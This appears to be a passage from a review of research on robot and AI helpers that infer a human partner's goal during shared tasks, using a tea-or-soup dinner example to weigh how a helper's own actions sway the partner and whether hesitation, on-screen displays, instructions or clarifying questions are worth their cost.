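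The robots in both cooking studies took turns with the person. If the same pattern holds with machines, people would change goals more often with a robot that moves at the same time as they do than with one that waits its turn. The robot moving at the same time would also have less time to detect each change.

### When a person goes along with a wrong guess

A partner who wanted tea may see the helper putting out soup bowls, decide that soup will do, and fetch the ladle. The helper then treats this as confirmation that its guess was right, even though its own action prompted the switch. Javdani and colleagues warn of a simpler version of this error, in which a robot counts its own movement of a shared arm as the user's. The error is harder to notice in the soup example because the person really did make the movement.

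To calculate its effect, let α be the probability that someone who wanted tea goes along with soup. Suppose the helper starts with a belief in soup of 0.60, and that a person acting on either goal does the matching job with a probability of 0.9. The probability that someone who wanted tea now does a soup job is:

α × 0.9 + (1 − α) × 0.1

If a helper assumes that nobody goes along with its lead (α = 0), seeing the person do one soup job raises its belief that they wanted soup from 0.60 to 0.93. If α is really 0.5, the belief should rise only to 0.73. If everyone goes along (α = 1), the job is no evidence of what the person wanted, and the belief should stay at 0.60.

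The mistake may do little harm for the rest of the meal, because the partner is now making soup and needs help with it. It does more harm if the helper uses tonight's meal to set its starting guess for later ones. Suppose the partner wants tea on half of all evenings and soup on the other half, the helper always begins with soup, and the partner goes along on half of the tea evenings. The pair will have soup 75 per cent of the time. A helper that learns from finished meals will then start by giving soup a probability of 0.75, well above the 0.60 at which it would fetch the ladle without watching any steps. From then on, it would hardly ever see what the partner would have chosen alone.

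Work on mutual adaptation between people and robots includes α in the model but uses it for a different purpose. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a person steers a robot arm towards one of several bottles, and the robot estimates both the person's goal and the probability that they will switch to a goal it indicates. The paper builds on earlier research in which a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. In that research, the robot disagrees with a person who seems adaptable, expecting them to switch to a better goal, and otherwise follows them.

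A person carrying a table with a robot can stop it by refusing to move, so a robot that only minimises the time taken has a reason to give way. It has no such reason when the person is using a joystick to steer an arm that can reach its own goal without them. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) proposes that the robot should suggest its own route but comply if the person insists on another, because refusing could lose their trust.

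These models assume that the robot knows which goal is better. This can be reasonable when both partners want the table out of the room and one direction is easier, but a helper doesn't know whether someone would rather have tea. The helper could instead use the same estimate of α to give less weight to the person's actions that follow its own lead.

### Do people follow a machine's lead?

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that another agent's early move changes a person's goal. They paired people with a simple program in a grid game. The program did not respond to the players, so any adjustment was made by the people. People mostly avoided a destination that the program had revealed first, but this tendency was weaker the later the program revealed its choice.

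Some people also changed their minds after revealing a choice. When a player and the program revealed the same destination at the same moment, the player kept it 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent when one of them had moved first. Adjusting to the program also seems to have made people less efficient. In the first nine trials, they took an average of 1.67 more steps than necessary with the program, compared with 0.51 alone.

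In this game, unlike in the soup example, people moved away from the other player's choice, probably because they treated it as taken. Dinner is shared, so a partner there has more reason to go along with the helper's choice. But a partner who sees the helper heading for the teacups might still leave them to the helper and go for something else. If the helper expects the partner only to go along with its choice, it could take this division of work as a sign that the partner wants soup.

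So an early move can change what people do, but the grid game does not give a value for α in a shared task. To measure it, researchers could ask people privately what they want to make, give the robot a random first guess, and see how often the finished meal matches the robot's guess instead of what the person wanted. The participants would also need to know that their partner is a machine, since the players in the grid game did not.

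### Can steering be neutral between goals?

Active goal inference can steer someone towards an informative choice without steering them towards a particular goal. The spoon, for example, was equally useful for a parfait and for oatmeal, and the person remained free to choose sugar or salt. But this separation isn't guaranteed at every critical decision point, because the disagreement score measures how clearly a choice would reveal the goal, not how hard the robot has made each option.

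A simple way to check whether an action will sway an undecided partner is to calculate how much work it saves under each goal. Fetching the spoons saves 1 second for both tea and soup, so it gives the partner no new reason to prefer either. If the helper instead clears the path to the soup shelf, soup takes less effort, so more people with no strong preference will choose it, even though their next step may reveal their goal just as clearly as before.

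The cooking method partly fails this check. It measures how general an action is by how often it appears in the possible ways of making the 30 recipes. Seven are salads and three are pasta dishes, so an action that helps with every salad can score higher than one that helps with every pasta dish, even if the person is equally likely to want a salad or pasta. The robot also predicts how the person will respond based on the goal it currently rates most likely, so an early wrong guess affects which plans look promising.

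The second part of the robot's score is also hard to interpret. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes it in one place as favouring actions that would change the robot's belief, and in another as favouring actions likely to suit the person's goal. If the second description is accurate, the robot favours actions that fit what it already believes, which makes them a biased test of the person's goal.

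The good results in simulation don't show how the robot's actions would affect a real person's choice of meal. The simulated person had a fixed recipe and never made a mistake, so the robot could not have led them to make a different meal by putting out the wrong ingredients. A real person who hasn't decided yet is most likely to be swayed, and the method was not tested with anyone like that.

People who have already shown a goal seem harder to sway. In the grid game, the player revealed a destination before the program did in 29 trials, and kept it in 93 per cent of them. A helper can therefore reduce its influence by bringing the spoons first and leaving the milk and the ladle until the partner has picked up a cup or a bowl. When the helper updates its starting guess for the next evening, it should give most weight to choices the partner made before it had favoured either meal.

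## How should an AI show uncertainty or ask about the goal?

So far, the helper has tried to work out the meal without revealing its doubts. The partner knows whether it is tea or soup, so the helper may get the answer much sooner by showing that it is unsure. It can do this through its movements, by displaying its guesses, or in words. The message is useful only if people understand it and the pair then works better. Researchers have tested people's understanding much more often than they have tested whether the pair works better.

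The helper may also be unsure about something other than the goal. If it doesn't know what the meal is, the partner should name the meal. If it can't tell which of two jugs holds the milk, the partner should point to the right one, and if it can't lift the soup tureen, the partner should lift it instead. A pause mid-reach can look the same in all three cases. In *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023) also separate a robot's uncertainty from its ability to express it and from a person's ability to understand the expression, and a message can fail at any of these points.

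### Hesitating over a shared object

When two people reach for the same thing, one of them may slow down or pull back. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) studied whether a robot arm could communicate this way, starting from how hesitant human arm movements differ from ordinary ones. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) used recorded hesitations to design a hesitation movement for robots, based on how the arm's acceleration changes during a reach. People recognised the robot's movement as hesitation both when they watched it and when they shared a task with the robot.

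Moon compared this movement with the abrupt stop that industrial robots typically use to avoid a collision. People understood what the hesitation meant, but it did not significantly improve or harm the team's performance or people's opinion of the robot.

Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) later identified the features of hesitation that people use to negotiate who goes first, and built them into a robot's movements. In an experiment with people, this robot handled conflicts more effectively than one that simply stopped. This may be because a stop alone doesn't show whether the robot is giving way.

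In all of this work, the robot and the person need the same object and have to settle who gets it. The robot already has a definite goal, so the results don't show whether a robot can use hesitation to show people that it is unsure what they want.

### Slowing down in proportion to doubt

The robot in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It* (Hough and Schlangen, 2017) comes closer to the problem at the dinner table. A person tells it which puzzle piece to pick up and where to put it. The robot updates the probability of each piece after every word, and starts moving before the sentence is finished. Its confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest pieces. When it reaches a piece, it waits before picking it up:

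waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

The robot also moves its arm more slowly when its average confidence so far is low. If the helper at the table used this rule with a belief of 0.60 in tea and 0.40 in soup, its confidence would be 0.20, and it would hold its hand over the milk for 2.4 seconds. With a belief of 0.90 in tea, it would wait only 0.6 seconds. The wait gives the person time to object. Once the arm is more than halfway to a piece, the robot treats a "no" or a change of description as a correction and changes course.

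Eleven people watched videos of someone else instructing the robot and rated how confident it seemed after each piece. Their ratings correlated with its actual confidence at 0.73. For a second version of the robot, which always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds, the correlation was 0.40. Viewers could still see this version reach for a wrong piece and correct itself, which probably explains why they did better than chance.

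The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The 88 ratings behind each correlation come from the same 11 people judging the same eight clips. While the robot waited to hear where to put a piece, its "confidence" depended only on time and began to fall after four seconds, a delay viewers could see for themselves. Hough and Schlangen did not measure whether the person giving instructions corrected mistakes sooner or finished faster.

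### Which movements look hesitant?

In July 2026, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, described hesitant movement in more detail. They split the motion of a robot's hand into two parts. One is its progress towards the target, which is negative when the hand retreats. The other is its movement around the target, which lets a camera on the hand see the object from another angle. From these they built four animated clips of an arm approaching the same object:

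| Intended impression | Pauses | Retreats | Other features | Viewers who chose the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 of 1.67 s | None | Quick approach | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | 2 of 1.25 s | None | Looks at the object from the side | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | 5 of 1.67 s | 3 slow ones of 5 cm | Slowest approach | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | 4 of 1.25 s | 1 abrupt one of 6 cm | Shivers | 38 of 55 |

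These scores are probably too high. Viewers saw all four clips together and chose from a list that contained all four labels, so they could work out some answers by elimination. Their descriptions from before they saw the list are better evidence. The most common word was "confused" for the hesitant clip and "scared" for the fearful one.

Fourteen viewers labelled the hesitant clip as fearful, which may have been because similar movements convey both states. Bector and colleagues changed one feature of a clip at a time and asked which version expressed the clip's state more strongly. Of 55 people, 54 thought that five retreats looked more hesitant than one. Longer pauses and a slower approach also made the arm look more hesitant, but all three changes made the fearful clip look more fearful too. A designer can therefore make a robot look less sure of itself fairly easily, but it is harder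 to control whether people see hesitation or fear. This matters because someone who would explain the task to a robot that seems confused might back away from one that seems scared.

The hesitant clip would also be too slow for the dinner table. Its pauses total 8.4 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds in the confident clip. The extra 6.7 seconds are more than the 4 seconds the helper could save by fetching the right item. A useful hesitation would have to be much shorter, and the study did not test how short it could be and still be noticed.

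Bector and colleagues designed the clips to express doubt about what the robot perceives, such as an object it can't identify. They did not ask viewers what the robot was unsure about, so the results can't show whether anyone would take the movement as a question about their own goal.

*Dance2Hesitate*, by Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026), provides recordings that could help robots show different degrees of hesitancy. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The start and target stayed the same, so the 66 recorded movements should differ mainly in how hesitant the dancers wanted them to look. The researchers also filmed 14 dancers making the same reach with their own arms and expressing extreme hesitancy with their whole bodies.

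A robot trained on these recordings could show different levels of hesitancy through the shape of its path as well as its speed. However, the researchers did not test whether other people can tell the three levels apart. They also treat hesitancy as a sign that the robot may fail at its task, which is different from not knowing what the person wants. They warn that a pause people take for caution in one setting may look like a malfunction in another.

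### Showing the inferred goals on a screen

A display can avoid this ambiguity by naming the goals the AI is considering. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested such a display in an online game. The player controlled a worker who had to walk to a numbered station. An AI "fetcher" had to infer the station from the player's steps, collect the matching tool and bring it there. The score depended on how many steps passed before the fetcher joined the worker.

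Whenever the player stepped away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the others. It committed to a station once that station's probability passed 0.95. Until then, it took steps that were useful for all the leading stations, or waited if there were no such steps.

The researchers analysed 279 players in three groups. One group saw none of the fetcher's reasoning, another always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and the third could click a button to see them. Everyone played each of four layouts three times. The groups needed almost the same number of steps and amount of time. They did not clearly differ in overall satisfaction or in how demanding they found the game.

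The display's benefits appeared only in players' written answers. Among players without the display, 36 per cent were confused by the fetcher's behaviour. Half of those who always had it explained that the fetcher was waiting to become more confident, and 49 per cent described trying to influence it. The display seems to have helped people understand the fetcher and feel that they could steer it. The evidence is weak because ChatGPT sorted the answers into themes, with one researcher checking the results, and the published percentages don't compare the groups on the same points. The satisfaction ratings don't support Amitai and colleagues' conclusion that the display also left people more satisfied.

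The researchers suggest that better understanding didn't lead to better scores because reading the display may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, which an overall rating of effort could miss. The game's design could explain the result more simply. Players could respond to the display only by walking. If it showed that the fetcher was still unsure, they could take a clearer route, but that route might be longer, and extra steps lowered the score. As with the wide path to the tea shelf, the clearer signal could take more effort than it saved.

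The fetcher's doubt could also disappear quickly. With only two stations left, one step away from either raises the other's probability to 1 ÷ 1.05, or 0.952, which is just above the threshold. Players may have had little time to act on the display. Players without the display could still watch the fetcher move and try another route on the next attempt. Many of them wrote that they tried to signal their station early, so they were already doing what a display might have encouraged.

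A display could be more useful when the AI stays unsure for longer or is confidently wrong, and when the person can correct it directly. If the helper's screen shows "soup" and the partner can tap "tea", the partner doesn't need to change course. The experiment did not test this. Amitai and colleagues do cite two earlier experiments in which an artificial partner communicated its intentions. In both, people trusted it more but did not perform better.

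### Combining an instruction with actions

An instruction can identify a goal more directly than a movement can, but people often leave out details they expect the listener to work out. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, measured how much such instructions help observers infer the goal. They showed 120 people animations of a person and a robot working together to reach one of four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Half of the participants also saw the person's instruction to the robot.

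In one animation, the person asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The person could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem is closer to a different door, so the goal is probably the yellow or the blue gem. The instruction narrows the choice without settling it. The average results follow the same pattern:

| Moment in the animation | Probability given to the true goal, with the instruction | Without the instruction |
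|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Middle | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| End | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The instruction made the biggest difference before anyone had moved, which is also when a helper has the most time to save. By the end, the actions had made the goal clear without it. These participants watched a team without having to help it, and they could learn from the robot's movements as well as the person's.

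Several of the same researchers then built an assistant called CLIPS, which they describe in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). It adds the person's words to the usual calculation:

P(goal | actions, words) is proportional to P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | plan for that goal)

To calculate the last term, CLIPS works out what the person and the assistant would each do under every goal. From each plan, it selects a few important steps that the person might mention. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to use the words they did to express those steps.

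Suppose the partner takes two steps towards the tea shelf and says, "Could you get the milk?" The steps raise the helper's belief that the partner is making tea to 0.69. If people are five times as likely to ask for milk when making tea as when making soup, the request raises it to 0.92. Without the request, reaching 0.92 would take six steps. The helper can now bring teaspoons as well as the milk. Actions can also clarify words. If the partner asks only for "the spoons", the two steps make teaspoons the better guess.

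Like the joystick system of Javdani and colleagues, CLIPS ignores its own actions when inferring the person's goal. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it might conclude that the person wanted a goal that needed no help. Like the gift-wrapping robot, CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. For example, when the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it picks the door that leads to both of the likely gems.

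Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems with gems and 25 household problems. They compared it with versions that used only part of the evidence:

| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Plan length compared with CLIPS, gems | Plan length compared with CLIPS, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | – | – |
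| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 26% longer | 33% longer |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 68% longer | 30% longer |

In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives. The request doesn't include a number, so the assistant has to infer from the plates that it should bring three of each.

A hundred people also judged the gem problems. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, a little below CLIPS, and mostly chose the same ways to help as CLIPS did. But they only rated the problems, and the partner who received the help was simulated, so the shorter plans don't show how much time a real person would save. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, which is weak evidence about current models.

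CLIPS can interpret instructions but can't ask for clarification, and its averaging shortcut assigns no value to asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

BALI, the method in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, can ask such questions. It is for a robot that cooks with a person and has no fixed list of recipes. The person states a broad preference, such as something sweet and healthy, and a language model proposes recipes that fit the preference and what the person has done so far.

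To decide when to ask, BALI measures how evenly its belief is spread over the possible goals. The calculation amounts to:

uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p over the goals) ÷ log(number of goals)

The robot's uncertainty is 1 when all the goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty is higher than a threshold for interrupting. That threshold jumps to a maximum after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't ask several questions in a row.

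Suppose a helper asks about the goal when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that falls from 1 to 0.6 over the eight steps after its last question. After four steps, the threshold is 0.8. If the helper's belief that the goal is tea is 0.69, its uncertainty is 0.89, so it asks. If its belief is 0.84, its uncertainty is 0.63, so it keeps watching. If its belief is still 0.84 four steps later, it asks, because the threshold has fallen to 0.6.

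This rule is simple, but unlike Horvitz's threshold for asking, it doesn't depend on whether the answer would change what the robot does next. BALI might interrupt the partner even when the robot is about to fetch the spoons, which suit either meal.

Once BALI has decided to ask, it considers several questions and picks the one it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. A good question divides the likely goals into groups. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait. The person doesn't have to name the recipe, which helps if they haven't fully decided.

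To simplify the calculation, BALI treats every answer as equally likely, which can lead it to choose a worse question. Suppose four recipes are equally likely. Asking "warm or chilled?" could split them into two pairs, leaving one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. Asking "is it oatmeal?" leaves none if the answer is yes and 1.58 bits if it is no. A "no" is three times as likely, so the average is 1.19 bits, and the first question is better. But BALI counts both answers equally, so it gets an average of 0.79 bits and chooses to ask about oatmeal.

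The 967 simulations used 30 recipes, which took about 23 steps on average. Without questions, the robot caused 4.9 extra steps per simulation. With questions, it caused 4.1 using a small language model and 3.1 using a larger one. It asked roughly two questions per simulation, so each question saved about 0.4 of a step with the small model and 0.9 with the larger one, though part of the higher figure may come from the larger model itself. By this measure, a question is worthwhile only if asking and answering it takes less time than it saves. This is plausible for a one-word answer, but less so if the person has to stop and think.

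The researchers also report that the robot made its last wrong guess about 7 per cent of the way through the task when it could ask questions, compared with 60 per cent when it couldn't. But they say that with questions it guessed correctly in 75 to 79 per cent of time steps, and a robot that made its last mistake so early should have been right more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of extra steps is therefore probably a more reliable measure.

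The simulated person never misunderstood a question or minded being asked. The researchers also ran three trials with members of their group who had not worked on the project. In one, the robot asked whether the person would use a pan or a bowl. The person chose the bowl, and the robot then helped with a salad, although the person marked one of its steps as a mistake. Three trials are too few to show whether people find the questions worthwhile. The robot also spent 12 to 14 seconds computing at each step, long enough for a partner to mistake the delay for doubt.

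### Who has worked with these systems?

Much of the evidence comes from people who only watched:

| Work | What people did | What the AI was unsure about | Effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Watched a robot, or shared a task with it | Who would take an object | No clear gain or loss |
| Moon and colleagues (2021) | Shared a task with a robot | Who would go first | Better than simply stopping |
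| Hough and Schlangen | Watched videos | Which piece the person meant | Not measured |
| Bector and colleagues | Watched animations | What it was perceiving | Not measured |
| Amitai and colleagues | Played with the AI | Where the person was going | No clear gain |
| Ying and colleagues | Watched animations | No AI helper to be unsure | Not measured |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Rated problems | The goal and the meaning of a request | Shorter plans, with a simulated partner |
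| BALI | Cooked with a robot, in three trials | The recipe | Fewer extra steps, with a simulated partner |

Only the players in the fetcher game and the three people who cooked with BALI worked with an AI that was unsure of their goal. The work on hesitating robots shows that people can recognise doubt in a robot's movement, but we don't yet know whether they would respond by making their own goal clearer.

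### What does each message cost?

Hesitating takes time, displaying uncertainty takes the partner's attention, and asking a question interrupts them. The earlier dinner-table example allows a rough comparison of acting at once and asking. In that example, a correct guess saves 4 seconds, a mistake loses 6 and a question takes 1. If the helper is 60% confident that the goal is tea and can only fetch the milk, acting at once saves nothing on average, while asking "Is it tea?" saves an average of 1.4 seconds.

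The helper could instead reach for the milk and pause over it for 1 second. Let r be the probability that a partner who wants soup notices and objects, which also takes 1 second. The average saving is:

0.6 × (4 − 1) − 0.4 × [r × 1 + (1 − r) × 6] = 2r − 0.6

In this calculation, a pause works like a question that the partner may miss. It saves 1.4 seconds, the same as the question, if the partner always notices it, 1.2 seconds if the partner notices 90 per cent of the time, and nothing at 30 per cent. With Hough and Schlangen's wait of 2.4 seconds, the pause is worthwhile only if the partner notices at least 72 per cent of the time.

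These figures leave out one advantage of the pause, which is that a partner who wants tea can carry on laying the table, whereas everyone has to answer a spoken question. People may also dislike being asked. Amitai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt that a robot's questions about their intentions were interruptions, though the researchers measured no harm to performance. If the partner dislikes a question as much as losing another second, asking saves only 0.4 seconds, and a pause is better if the partner notices it more than half the time.

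A partner has to glance away from the task to check a display of the helper's guesses, even when the guess is already right. Showing the guesses only on request limits this, but a partner who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to ask. People in the fetcher game didn't report more effort with either version, but someone carrying hot soup may have less attention to spare than someone sitting at a computer.

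The helper can also combine a movement with a word. If it holds its hand over the milk and says "Tea?", the movement already shows what it is about to do, so the question can be short. The partner can answer with a nod, and is less likely to miss a spoken question than a silent pause.
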